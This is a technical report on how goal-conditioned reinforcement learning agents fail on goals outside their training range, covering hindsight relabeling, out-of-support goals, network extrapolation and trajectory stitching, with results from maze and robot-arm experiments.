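# How goal-conditioned agents fail on goals beyond their training range

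## Goal-conditioned agents and the range of goals they train on

A goal-conditioned agent is a machine-learning system that takes a goal as part of its input, so one trained network can pursue many goals. An ordinary learning agent learns a single task, such as pushing a block to the center of a table, and has to be retrained for another. A goal-conditioned agent trains on many target positions, and afterwards a user can give it any position on the table, including one that never came up in training. Failures tend to start at the edge of the range of goals covered in training. Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Flow Policy*, note that robot policies trained to copy demonstrations often fail on goals that the demonstrations didn't cover.

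*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces goal conditioning to 1990 and 1991, when Schmidhuber and Huber gave a network extra input patterns that defined its current task. In *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993), Kaelbling introduced a learning algorithm designed for goals that change while the agent operates, and showed that what it learned for one goal transferred to others.

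### States, actions, goals and reward

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, divides time into steps. The state s is the situation at one step. For a robot arm at a table, it includes the arm's joint angles and the positions of the blocks. The action a is the motor command the agent issues, after which the environment moves to a new state. The goal g describes a wanted outcome. It can be a complete state or only part of one, such as the position of the red block, in which case a function φ maps each state to the goal it achieves. A goal can also be a looser condition that many different states satisfy, such as collecting one piece of wood, which is one of 512 goals in the survival game used in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026).

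A goal-conditioned policy π(a|s,g) is a rule that chooses an action from the current state and the goal. Training looks for the policy with the highest value of

J(π) = E[ r(s₀,a₀,g) + γ r(s₁,a₁,g) + γ² r(s₂,a₂,g) + … ]

*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the objective in which E is the average over start states, goals drawn from a distribution p(g), and the actions and state changes that follow. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward r is sparse: it is 1 when φ(s) lies within a small tolerance of g, and 0 otherwise. A robot that leaves the block just outside the tolerance therefore gets the same reward as one that never touches it.

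Many papers, including *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), instead give a reward of −1 for every step and 0 on arrival. The choice matters little. If the episode ends when the agent arrives after T steps, the first scheme yields a return of γᵀ and the second yields −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). The second return increases with γᵀ, so both schemes rank policies in the same order and favor reaching the goal sooner.

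The average in J(π) covers only the goals that p(g) can produce. Two policies that act the same on those goals have the same J(π), however they act on other goals. The agent's behavior on an untrained goal therefore depends on how its network generalizes from the goals it trained on.

A goal-conditioned value function V(s,g) estimates the same discounted sum from state s, which roughly measures how likely the agent is to reach g and how soon. Earlier systems kept a separate estimate for each goal. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained one network for all goals, and the paper's title became the name for such networks. One part of the network turned the state into a list of numbers, another did the same for the goal, and combining the two lists gave the value.

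Schaul and colleagues also ran an early test of how well a network handles goals it has not trained on. After training on a random half of the goals in a small grid world, the network gave useful values for the other half. They then trained an agent on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested it on goals in the fourth. The agent scored 24 percent, give or take 8, on a scale where random movement scores 0 percent and the best possible policy scores 100. Even this score depended on a favorable setup in which states and goals shared the same features, so what the network had learned about locations in the fourth room as states could help when those locations became goals.

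### Hindsight relabeling

Sparse rewards are hard to learn from because an untrained robot almost never puts the block where it should go, so nearly every episode returns the same reward. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, solved this by storing each episode again with its goal replaced by one the robot did reach. The substitution is legitimate because the goal affects the agent's actions but not the physics. It requires a learning method that can use actions chosen for a different goal.

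Suppose the robot is given the goal G, but its five pushes move the block from A through B, C, D and E to F, without reaching G. Relabeling can pair each position with any later position as the goal. The goal can be B, C, D, E or F from A, any of the last four from B, and so on until E, where it can only be F. This gives 15 successful examples from the failed attempt. *GCHR* (2025) writes the set of goals available at step t as {φ(sₜ′) : t ≤ t′ ≤ T}, where T is the last step.

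Many pairs are missing from this attempt. It has no example of moving the block from F back to A, because pushing the block one way doesn't demonstrate how to push it back. G stays in memory only as a goal the robot missed. If a second attempt took the block from D to a new position H, the data would still contain no trip from A to H, although they would contain trips from A to D and from D to H. No pair can span more steps than its episode lasted, and long pairs are rare even within that limit. If training picks one of the five pushes at random and then a random later position as the goal, about 46 percent of the examples have a goal one step away and 4 percent have a goal five steps away.

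Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabeling on a toy task of flipping bits in a string until it matches a target. A standard learner could solve the task for at most 13 bits, while the same learner with relabeling easily solved it for 50. On three simulated robot tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck and lifting a block), training without relabeling solved none, and training with it solved all three almost perfectly. Substitute goals worked best when they came from later in the same episode. Matthews and colleagues call the technique ubiquitous for tasks with this kind of reward.

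A footnote in the 2017 paper shows that the choice of training goals in p(g) can determine whether a robot learns to lift a block at all. At first, the robot learned the task only when half the episodes began with the block already in the gripper. The team later found that the robot could learn without this help if some of the targets were on the table and others in the air.

### Where the data come from and how the agent learns from them

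In online training, the agent gathers its own data. It receives a goal, acts, stores the episode under the original and the substitute goals, updates its network and starts again. The training range can grow because a better policy reaches new states, and relabeling turns those states into goals. The agent can also correct its mistakes. If the network overrates a route, the agent tries it and the failure goes into the data.

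Offline training starts from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and allows no further trials. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a widely used set of test tasks, defines the aim as reaching any state from any other in as few steps as possible. The recordings need not show purposeful behavior. In the block tasks, a scripted arm repeatedly picks up a random block and puts it down in a random place. *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same setting. Here the dataset fixes the training range, and the agent gets no later experience that could correct an error about a pair of starting state and goal missing from the recordings.

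Behavioral cloning is the simplest way to learn from such recordings. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) describes how the method draws a trajectory, picks a state and the action taken there, and uses a random later state from the same trajectory as the goal. The method then adjusts the policy to maximize the average of log π(a|s,g), treating the recorded action as correct for that goal. It uses no reward and doesn't compare routes, so if the recorded arm reached F by a detour, the policy learns the detour. On the single-cube task in OGBench, cloning succeeded 6 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the best value-learning method.

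Temporal-difference learning estimates Q(s,a,g), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting well for goal g. After each transition to a state s′, the update moves Q(s,a,g) toward r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′,g), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate at the next state. Value therefore spreads backward from the goal one transition at a time, and it can cross from one trajectory to another. In an example by Ghugare and colleagues, some trajectories lead from state 2 to state 3 and others from 3 to 4, but none leads from 2 to 4. Cloning never trains on reaching 4 from 2, however much data the same sources produce, but temporal-difference learning can carry the value of reaching 4 back to 3 and then to 2.

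That step works only if the learner replays the transition from 2 to 3 with 4 as its goal. Substitute goals from the same episode never supply that combination, so they have to come from other episodes, or the learner has to update its estimates for every goal at every transition, as Kaelbling's algorithm did. The example also makes the method look a little better than it is, because outside small grids two trajectories rarely pass through exactly the same state. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) found that in a block-moving game, network size mattered much more than the use of temporal differences.

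### Ways for a goal to lie outside the range

A robot arm might be trained to push a single block on a table one meter wide and 60 centimeters deep. During training, the block always starts in one of two strips, each 25 centimeters wide, along the left and right edges of the table. The target is in the same strip, at most 20 centimeters from the start. The gripper's fingers stay closed, so the arm can only push.

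A target in the middle of the table is an out-of-support goal. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) gives the formal condition that the test distribution assigns some probability to a region where the training distribution assigns none. A rare target is different. If one training episode in ten thousand had used the middle of the table, longer training would eventually provide many examples there, but the training described here never puts a target there, however long it runs.

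The middle of the table lies inside the convex hull of the training goals, the smallest convex region that contains them all, because it is between the left and right strips where those goals lie. A network might handle goals there by interpolating between the two strips. A target ten centimeters above the table is outside the hull because every training target was on the surface. When goals have many dimensions, as camera images do, almost any new goal falls outside the hull.

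Suppose the training targets also specify the block's orientation, which is always lengthwise in the left strip and crosswise in the right. A crosswise target in the left strip is a new combination of familiar parts. Netanyahu and colleagues treat this as a special case of leaving the support, in which each part stays within its training range but the joint distribution doesn't cover the combination. The parts can also be the start and the goal. If the block starts in the left strip and the target is in the right one, the robot has trained on both positions many times, but never in the same episode.

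Reaching a target at the far end of the same strip, 50 centimeters away, involves a longer horizon, meaning more steps than any training episode required. Crossing from one strip to the other changes two things at once, as many real tests do, because it also takes more steps than any training episode.

A test can add objects to the scene, such as three blocks instead of one, which changes the agent's input. It can also keep the number of objects the same but require the agent to move more of them. Bortkiewicz and colleagues, for example, trained an agent on boards with three boxes, one of them already on its target, and then tested it on boards where all three had to move. In both cases, the agent needs to be compared with agents trained on the full number, because tasks with more blocks are harder even when training and test numbers match. In OGBench, where training and test scenes have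 the same number of cubes, the best success rate with exact positions as input fell from 68 percent for one cube to 40 for two, 4 for three and 0 for four.

The training range therefore covers start-goal pairs as well as goals. Jung and colleagues divide research on these failures into work on new pairings of familiar states and goals and work on goals that are themselves new. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) uses the distinction in its scoring, with one success rate for pairs that a single data-collecting policy could have linked and another for pairs that only a mixture of those policies could link. The distinction helps diagnose failures because a network that fails on a familiar goal from a new start has at least learned to respond to that goal from some other start, while it may not have learned to respond to a new goal from any start.

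### Missing skill or misused goal

An agent may fail because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the goal it was given. The target in the air requires a missing skill, since an arm that has only pushed with closed fingers will not lift a block, whatever goal it receives. The target at the far end of the strip is less clear, since three ordinary pushes would get the block there. If the arm stalls when given the far target but succeeds when given three nearer targets in turn, it had the skill, but the far goal did not trigger it. This report calls the second kind of failure an entangled goal encoding. The network can produce the behavior, but its internal form of the goal leads to that behavior only for goals and pairings like those in training.

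A success rate of zero can result from either a missing skill or an entangled goal encoding, and telling them apart takes tests that vary the goal input while the required behavior stays fixed. An unfamiliar goal can also lead the agent into unfamiliar states, as when the block slides out of its strip, and the policy may then fail for a reason that has little to do with how it processes goals. A missing skill calls for more or different practice, while an entangled encoding calls for another way of presenting the goal. The distinction also matters for the orthogonality thesis, the philosophical claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If an agent is competent only at the goals it trained on, it may lose much of that competence when given a new one.

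## Goals outside the region covered in training

In a small 2023 experiment, Yang and colleagues used a point moving on a plane to isolate the effect of goals from a region that the training data leave out. The state s and the goal g are pairs of coordinates, and each action shifts the point by at most 1 in either coordinate. The recorded trajectories and their goals lie mainly in the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test goals lie all the way around that circle and a larger one of radius 20.

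The ideal policy fits on one line:

π(s,g) = clip(g − s, −1, 1)

The rule subtracts the current position from the goal and clips each coordinate of the difference to between −1 and 1. From the center, it moves up ten times to reach (0,10) and down ten times to reach (0,−10). (The paper prints the clip range as 0 to 1, presumably by mistake, since that would rule out every move down or to the left.) A network that learned this rule from the upper half could reach any goal on the plane, but the training data don't favor it over rules that differ only in the lower half.

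### Results on the half circle

The team compared several ways of learning from recordings. Its version of behavioral cloning uses only the recorded goals, and a variant called GCSL adds hindsight relabeling. Weighted imitation (WGCSL) also copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to better results than a learned value function had estimated. Hindsight value learning combines relabeling with temporal-difference learning and picks the action with the highest estimated value. Pessimistic value learning adds a penalty that lowers the value of actions missing from the recordings. The table gives success rates in percent for three datasets, averaged over five training runs.

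| Method | 10 clean trajectories, radius 10 / 20 | 10 noisy trajectories, radius 10 / 20 | 50 noisy trajectories, radius 10 / 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 67 / 45 | 29 / 6 | 57 / 10 |
| Cloning with relabeling | 72 / 3 | 66 / 12 | 98 / 33 |
| Weighted imitation | 82 / 40 | 94 / 53 | 96 / 81 |
| Hindsight value learning | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 60 / 16 |
| Pessimistic value learning | 39 / 1 | 52 / 16 | 84 / 75 |

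If the test goals are spread evenly around the circle, an agent that reached every goal in the upper half and none in the lower half would score 50 at radius 10. Cloning scored 67 on clean data, so it must have reached some lower goals, using downward moves that the demonstrations hardly contained. It did much worse on noisy data because it copies bad moves as closely as good ones. Weighted imitation performed well on all three datasets.

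On the outer circle, relabeling lowered the score for cloning on clean data from 45 percent to 3 percent, perhaps because it fills the training set with goals close to the point's current position. The good scores with fifty noisy trajectories call for caution, because some of those paths probably wandered into the lower half, which would have extended the training range.

### Why pessimism confines an agent to its data

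Pessimism is meant to keep a value learner from overrating actions that are missing from the data. The learner compares all possible actions, including these, and offline training never corrects an estimate that is too high. Hindsight value learning overrated such actions, produced odd trajectories and scored zero on both small datasets.

The penalty removes that fault by lowering the value of unrecorded actions relative to recorded ones. In the clean data, recordings go up or sideways from the center of the circle. Reaching the goal (0,−10) requires moving down, but training has lowered the value of downward moves for every goal in the data. The network is likely to carry that low value over to the new goal, so an upward or sideways move rates highest. When trained on clean data, the pessimistic agent stayed in the upper semicircle.

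Changing the strength of the penalty did not help much. Yang and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 5, and with clean data the agent never exceeded 45 percent on the inner circle or 9 percent on the outer one. With a weight of zero, the method is plain hindsight value learning, which did even worse, so pessimism can't fully explain the poor results.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of pessimism in value estimates matters more than its amount. They trained networks on deliberately lowered value estimates for a two-jointed arm whose hand must reach the center of a circle. In training, the arm's shoulder sat at one of four points on the circle, a quarter turn apart, and in testing it sat at other points. When they lowered the values in the same way at all four points, the test return stayed at 0.99, even with an error about ten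 times the highest possible return. When the lowering broke the symmetry between the points, an error a tenth as large left the training return perfect but cut the test return to 0.68. They also proved a version of this result for infinitely wide networks.

The half-circle data are lopsided in this way, because they make the learner pessimistic about going down but not up. If Weltevrede and colleagues are right, the remedy is to even out the data, for instance by adding rotated copies, rather than to weaken the penalty. However, their test varied the arm's position but not its goal, so applying their result to new goals is an inference.

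### A bound and its limits

Yang and colleagues also derived an upper limit on how much return a policy loses on test goals compared with an ideal expert:

loss ≤ 2R/(1−γ)² · [ imitation loss + expert gap + d₁(T,S) + √((log 2|Π| + log 1/δ)/2m) ]

R is the highest reward and γ is the discount factor. The imitation loss measures how much the policy's actions differ from those in the weighted recordings it copies. The expert gap measures how much those weighted recordings differ from the ideal expert. The distribution shift d₁(T,S) compares the start-goal pairs in the test, T, with those in training, S. In the last term, m is the number of training samples, |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from, and δ the accepted chance that the inequality fails.

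The derivation takes four steps. The loss in return is at most a constant times the average difference between the policy's actions and the expert's. By the triangle inequality, that difference is at most the difference between the policy and the recordings plus the difference between the recordings and the expert. Moving from training pairs to test pairs adds at most d₁, provided the expert follows the same rule in both. Estimating the imitation loss from a finite sample adds the square-root term. Weighted copying can reduce the imitation loss, better value estimates can reduce the expert gap, and relabeling can reduce the square-root term because it enlarges the dataset.

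The bound stops being useful for out-of-support goals because of its shift term, d₁, which equals twice the largest difference between the probabilities that T and S give to any one region. If every test goal lies where training has no probability, d₁ takes its maximum of 2. The robot experiments in the same paper used γ = 0.98 and a top reward of 1, which makes the factor in front 5,000, so the bound allows a loss of 10,000 or more. No agent can lose more than 50, the discounted total of a reward of 1 at every step forever, so the bound is true but uninformative. For it to fall below 50, T and S would have to differ by less than half a percentage point of probability on every region, even if every other term were zero. The shift term also doesn't depend on distance, so a goal one millimeter outside the training region counts the same as one at the far end of the table.

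A second theorem in the paper shows that uniform coverage of all start-goal pairs minimizes the worst possible shift, which supports giving rare pairs more weight. But reweighting multiplies a pair's existing probability, so a pair with probability zero stays at zero.

Later theory explains why a better proof alone would not fix this. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) points out that for any limited range of training inputs, infinitely many functions match inside the range and differ arbitrarily outside it. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the function itself. *Into the danger zone* (2026) assumes the function is sufficiently regular and derives error rates that depend only on where the test points can lie, not on how likely each one is. Existing theory, it notes, mostly covers small shifts and adds a penalty for the mismatch, much as the 2023 bound does. How far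 the new guarantee extends depends on how regular the function is. The results center on holomorphic functions, which are smooth in a strong sense. Even the ideal half-circle policy is not holomorphic, because clipping puts a corner in it.

### From the half circle to robot arms

This analysis led to GOAT (Generalizable Offline goAl-condiTioned RL), which copies recorded actions after relabeling and weights each sample by the product of three factors. The first grows exponentially with the action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the value estimate. The second cuts the weight of low-advantage samples to a twentieth. The third is larger where five separately trained value functions disagree, a sign that the data there are thin.

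Yang and colleagues tested GOAT on simulated robots that reach, push, slide or lift. For most tasks, they trained only on recordings from one region, such as the right half of the table. Nine test tasks stayed inside the training region, and 17 moved the goal, the start or both outside it. The results table shows average success rates in percent. Its GOAT figures are for the best version, which also uses a modified loss for the value functions.

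| Method | 9 tasks inside the region | 17 tasks outside |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT | 91.2 | 70.9 |
| Weighted imitation (WGCSL) | 88.1 | 62.1 |
| Pessimistic value learning | 68.7 | 46.5 |
| Cloning with relabeling | 62.3 | 28.8 |
| Hindsight value learning | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Cloning | 59.5 | 21.7 |

The paper suggests that pessimism may have held value learning back outside the region, but the results support this only partly. Pessimistic value learning kept about two thirds of its success rate when the tasks moved outside, while GoFAR, another weighted imitation method, kept about half (falling from 83.3 to 40.5 percent). The pessimistic learner was already weak inside the region, which accounts for some of its weakness outside.

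Most of GOAT's gains also came from choosing better recorded actions to copy, although no recording showed the test region. Adding the advantage weight, which favors those actions, to relabeled cloning raised success outside the region from 28.8 to 53.1 percent. The disagreement weight, which rebalances the goals to reduce distribution shift, added 4.5 points, a smaller share of the gain than the theory of distribution shift would suggest.

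Some tasks test a new goal and a new starting position separately. In box pushing, the best version of GOAT scored 21 points lower when only the goal was moved to the untrained side of the table, and 17 points lower when only the start was moved there. In puck sliding, it scored 37 points lower with a new goal but only 2 points lower with a new start, so it evidently coped with a puck in an unfamiliar place as long as the target was familiar. The trouble with new goals may come from an entangled goal encoding, but the recordings may also have rarely shown a puck being hit from right to left, in which case the agent lacked the skill. In lifting, the learning method made a large difference. Cloning fell from 72 percent at low targets to 3 percent at high ones, while GOAT fell from 99 to 78 percent.

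### How networks continue beyond their data

When a network has no data on a goal, its output depends on how it continues the pattern it fitted, not on any of these weights. Many networks, including those in the robot experiments above, consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. A network built from these units computes a piecewise linear function.

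Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that beyond the training data, a network's output quickly becomes a straight line along any direction from the origin. In their tests, a linear fit explained more than 99 percent of the variation in output in that region. They proved the result for very wide two-layer networks and found the same pattern in experiments with other depths and widths. A network trained on a quadratic or cosine function therefore becomes inaccurate soon after it leaves the training range. Researchers had reported such failures on simple polynomials as early as 1992.

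Extrapolating in a straight line is sometimes right. In the half-circle task, each coordinate of the ideal action stays constant as a distant goal moves farther away, and a straight line can represent a constant. From the center, the right move for (0,20) is one step up, the same as for (0,10), so a network that extends what it learned at radius 10 chooses the correct action.

The lower half is harder. Xu and colleagues proved that a ReLU network recovers a linear rule everywhere if it has enough training data extending in all directions from the origin. When they restricted some input coordinates to one sign, errors grew much larger. Training goals on the half circle are similarly restricted because their vertical coordinate is always positive, so the data don't determine the slope of the network's output for negative values. Different training runs can produce different slopes, some of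 which may happen to point the right way.

A network's predictions can also level off. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that predictions often drift toward a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. On the half circle, that guess would be roughly the average recorded action, which points up, so an agent that fell back on it would move away from every goal in the lower half. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes both behaviors as one mechanism. Without data outside the region, training creates no new pieces there, so the outermost piece, sloping or flat, extends indefinitely. In both cases the agent still acts, and nothing in the action shows that the goal was unfamiliar.

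### The convex hull as a criterion

Whether a new goal lies inside the convex hull of the training goals is a poor test of whether it is safe. In the half-circle example, the training goals lie along the upper arc, so their hull is the whole upper half disk. The goal (0,2) is inside the hull but 8 units from the nearest training goal, while (0,11) is outside it but only 1 unit from a training goal. The goal (0,−10) lies outside both the hull and the support, about 14 units from the nearest training goal. Relabeling would make (0,2) a training goal, because a point moving from the center to (0,10) passes through it.

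The hull also depends on how the goal is represented. In polar coordinates, every training goal has radius 10 and the hull shrinks to a line segment, so (0,2), which has radius 2, is outside it. Changing coordinates doesn't affect whether a goal is in the support, as long as different goals still have different coordinates. An encoding that gives different goals the same coordinates can change this, which is sometimes useful. In an example from *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, a network that gets x as its input fits sin(x) between −π and π but is wrong outside that interval. If its inputs are sin(x) and cos(x) instead, points outside the interval map to the same circle as the training points, so the network no longer has to extrapolate.

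The rule fails in high dimensions, because a point lies outside the convex hull if it is more extreme than every training point in even one direction, and there are many directions. The appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that this happens even when training and test points come from the same distribution. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. It states that a new point almost surely falls inside the hull only if the training set has more than about 2^(d/2)/d points. The theorem is a limit for large d, but applying the formula directly at d = 100 gives about 11 trillion examples.

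Balestriero and colleagues found the same trend in image data. For the CIFAR image set, which has 50,000 training images, they took a trained network's internal features and kept a random subset. With 10 features, 92 percent of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images, compared with 21 percent with 20 features and none with 30. Image classifiers nevertheless do well on test images outside the hull, so they concluded that being inside or outside the hull does not indicate how well a model generalizes.

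Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputed the claim that networks always extrapolate. He found that the last hidden layer of image classifiers could be compressed from 128 numbers to between 4 and 8 while keeping the accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training examples. With 16 numbers, about half did, so he could test whether hull membership or distance to the nearest training example better predicted errors. Distance was the better predictor in most of his tests.

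The two sides disagree about how to use the word "extrapolation", but neither considers the hull a good predictor of whether an agent will reach a goal. For goals given as camera images, the hull is close to useless because almost every goal lies outside it, including those that the agent reaches easily. More recent work, such as *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026), cites the high-dimensional argument as a reason to develop methods that address out-of-support prediction directly. Distance from the training goals is a better guide than the hull, but it is also incomplete. The goal (0,20) is 10 units from the nearest training goal and (0,−2) is about as far, but (0,20) needs only familiar upward moves, while (0,−2) needs a move that the clean data hardly contain.

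### Recent measurements

The problem persists in newer systems. Jung and colleagues measured it in October 2026 on five simulated manipulation tasks where the robot is given camera images and an explicit goal, such as the target position of an object. Their standard policy, a generative model trained to copy demonstrations, reached 30 percent of the goals outside the demonstrated region. On two real-robot tasks, placing a mug and inserting a pipette, it reached 18 percent. Their own method, which describes a new goal as a demonstrated goal plus a difference, reached 79 percent in simulation and 50 percent on the real robots.

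When a Transformer replaced the standard policy's simple network, success outside the training region fell from 30 to 20 percent, although the trained variants all succeeded 94 to 99 percent of the time inside it. For the standard policy, lower error on held-out data from the training region also did not consistently accompany lower error outside it. This fits the theory, since a more flexible network can extrapolate from the same training data in more ways.

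New combinations of familiar parts also cause failures. For example, the training goals include horizontal coordinates of 0 and vertical coordinates of 2, but never the point (0,2). In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built eight tasks to test such combinations in robots that plan with a world model, a network that predicts what each action will do. They trained models on recordings of an agent pushing a T-shaped block to a target, then used them to plan paths that steer the agent around the block. The models did poorly, even though the new task needs only ordinary movement on a plane, and all the positions and actions involved occur in the recordings.

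The failures stem from the training recordings, in which an agent trying to push a block almost always moves toward it when far away. A model can therefore predict the next image from the current one and ignore the action, so it predicts badly when a plan includes moving away. Nam and colleagues found failures across several kinds of world model. Giving predictors exact positions instead of images did not remove the problem, so poor vision can't be the only cause.

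Unlike offline agents, agents that can practice after training can learn to reach goals outside their training range. Yang and colleagues trained agents on one side of the table and then let them practice on both sides, and most learned faster than an agent without prior training. *Act2Goal* (2025) reports that real robots' success on difficult tasks outside the training distribution rose from 30 to 90 percent within minutes of practice, with hindsight relabeling and no outside reward. A few minutes are unlikely to be enough to learn manipulation from scratch, so the robots probably had most of the needed movements already and mainly learned to connect them to the new goals.

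## Goals farther away than any practised

An agent can fail on a goal it has trained on thousands of times if no training attempt went from its starting point to that goal. Hindsight relabeling leaves such gaps because it takes substitute goals only from the same attempt. In the earlier block example, one attempt went from A to D and another from D to H, but the agent never practised going from A to H.

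Researchers use "stitching" to mean joining pieces of different trajectories. Ghugare and colleagues point out that the word is also used for finding a rare shortcut in the data and for improving on the policies that collected the data. Reaching distant goals mainly requires the narrower ability to connect a start and a goal that never occur in the same trajectory. A joined route is usually longer than any of its parts, so tests of stitching also tend to test whether agents can reach more distant goals.

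### Pairs that more data won't supply

Ghugare and colleagues made the problem precise by assuming that several controllers collected the data and that each trajectory came from just one of them. Suppose one controller always pushes the block from A through D to F, and the other always pushes it from D to H. If a policy β clones the pooled data without any goal input, its actions don't depend on which controller it has been imitating, so from D it sometimes pushes the block to F and sometimes to H. By a classical result, β visits each position as often as the two controllers do on average. But its start-goal pairs differ from theirs, because β sometimes pushes the block from A to H, which neither controller ever does.

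Their measure of stitching compares two average success rates:

gap = E[success on pairs (s,g) produced by β] − E[success on pairs (s,g) produced by single controllers]

A strongly negative gap means that the agent succeeds on the pairs it trained on but not on the joined ones. The usual guarantees for supervised learning cover only new samples from the training distribution, and the trip from A to H has probability zero under that distribution. Ghugare and colleagues therefore predicted that goal-conditioned cloning would not stitch, even with unlimited data.

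Testing the prediction required new datasets, because most of the test pairs in D4RL, the set of mazes researchers had used to test stitching, occur together in the training data. That may explain why cloning had scored well there. In the new datasets, each controller stays within one region of a maze, and the tests start in one region and end in another. The team tried two cloning methods: RvS, a plain network, and the Decision Transformer, which also takes the history of states and actions as input. Both struggled, whether steering a point or a four-legged robot called the ant. In the point mazes, ten times as much data barely helped the Decision Transformer, and extra layers made no difference. The team attributes the few successes to accidental regularities in the data.

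### Borrowing goals from other trajectories

Ghugare and colleagues propose changing the training examples but not the cloning method. They first sort all recorded states into clusters of nearby states. During training, they draw an ordinary example, such as the push made at A with D as its goal. With some probability, they then pick another state from D's cluster, often from a different trajectory, and replace the goal with a later state from that trajectory. If they pick the start of the second attempt, the new goal can be H, and the policy also learns to make the recorded push at A when the goal is H.

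They proved that this procedure approximately samples pairs that need one join, provided the controllers reach nearby states with similar probability, but the proof doesn't cover routes that need several joins. In practice, success rose by up to a factor of 2.5. RvS improved on five of the six mazes and on all four tasks with camera images, and the Decision Transformer improved on three of those four.

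The method can attach an unreachable goal to a recorded action because states that look nearby may be hundreds of steps apart, such as two states with similar coordinates on opposite sides of a thin wall. An alternative called swapped augmentation takes goals at random from any trajectory, which makes these bad matches more common. A temporal-difference learner can tolerate random goals because it estimates how good the recorded action is for each one. Cloning treats the recorded action as correct, so a bad match trains the agent to take the wrong action for that goal.

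In *MGDA*, Lei, Zhang and Wang (2024) added a check. They trained a network to predict the result of an action, and accepted a nearby state as a link only if the network predicted that one step from there would lead to the original goal. They tested this with DWSL, a weighted form of cloning, on the point mazes of Ghugare and colleagues. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Maze | DWSL, 100,000 transitions | DWSL, 100 million | DWSL with MGDA, 100,000 | DWSL with MGDA, 100 million |
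|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50.2 | 63.7 | 72.4 | 91.2 |
| Medium | 21.3 | 28.3 | 52.6 | 63.4 |
| Large | 11.3 | 21.3 | 36.7 | 56.1 |

On every maze, the augmented learner did better with 100,000 transitions than the plain learner did with 100 million. More data helped the plain learner a little, by about ten points on average, although Lei and colleagues describe this as no improvement.

Lei and colleagues found that the original augmentation worked on the smallest maze but often did worse than random swapping on the two larger ones, which doesn't fit well with the gains that Ghugare and colleagues reported. The two teams applied it to different cloning methods, which may explain the difference. With camera images, MGDA sometimes added almost nothing on the medium and large mazes. A third approach brings value estimates back into supervised learning. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning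 and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) attributes the limited stitching of a similar earlier method to its lack of such estimates.

### Stitching with learned values

Value learners don't need copied actions with borrowed goals attached, but they also have trouble with long joins. Bortkiewicz and colleagues trained agents to carry boxes on a six-by-six board divided into quarters. The agents always carried boxes to an adjacent quarter in training, then had to carry them to the diagonal quarter in testing. The starts and goals were therefore familiar, but their pairing was new.

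With one box, a temporal-difference learner was almost perfect in both training and testing, while two methods that learn from complete trajectories did much worse on diagonal moves. The temporal-difference learner's score fell with each added box, reaching zero with four. The safe route was to move every box to an adjacent quarter and then to the goal, but the agent sometimes moved one box diagonally too soon, creating an arrangement it had never seen in training. Because that state was unfamiliar too, the goal alone can't explain the failure.

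In a test where the arrangements stayed familiar, methods that learn from complete trajectories could stitch too. As noted earlier, larger networks helped in that test, whereas extra layers did nothing for the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer copied actions from fixed recordings, while the agents in this test learned values from 500 million steps of their own practice. Larger networks may help only when the training method gives them something to stitch together.

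OGBench tests stitching on a larger scale. Park and colleagues define goal stitching as joining trajectories to reach new goals, and note that it is useful even when every recorded trajectory is optimal. The benchmark's "stitch" datasets contain only short trips, so an agent must join many of them to cross a maze. The longest routes in the mazes take about 600 steps for a point, 1,000 for the ant and 3,000 for a humanoid robot, compared with about 400 in the older D4RL ant maze. Each maze has five test pairs of start and goal.

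The largest humanoid maze is still hard with this kind of data. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, reached a 26.5 percent success rate on it, about ten times that of the best earlier method they tested. Their network can represent only distances that obey the triangle inequality. This design comes with a theory of how short trips can prepare an agent for long ones.

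### Planning invariance

Nearer targets, given in turn, might help the earlier robot arm push its block to the far end of a strip. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study policies for which this kind of help makes no difference. They call a policy planning invariant if it chooses the same action for a distant goal g as for a waypoint w on the way there:

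π(a|s,g) = π(a|s,w)

The waypoint comes from a planner that uses a distance d between states. The distance has to be a quasimetric, so it obeys the triangle inequality

d(s,g) ≤ d(s,w) + d(w,g)

but may differ between the two directions of travel. A robot can push a block off a table in one step and need far longer to get it back. The planner picks a waypoint w that makes the right-hand side as small as possible, which means that stopping at w adds nothing to the trip.

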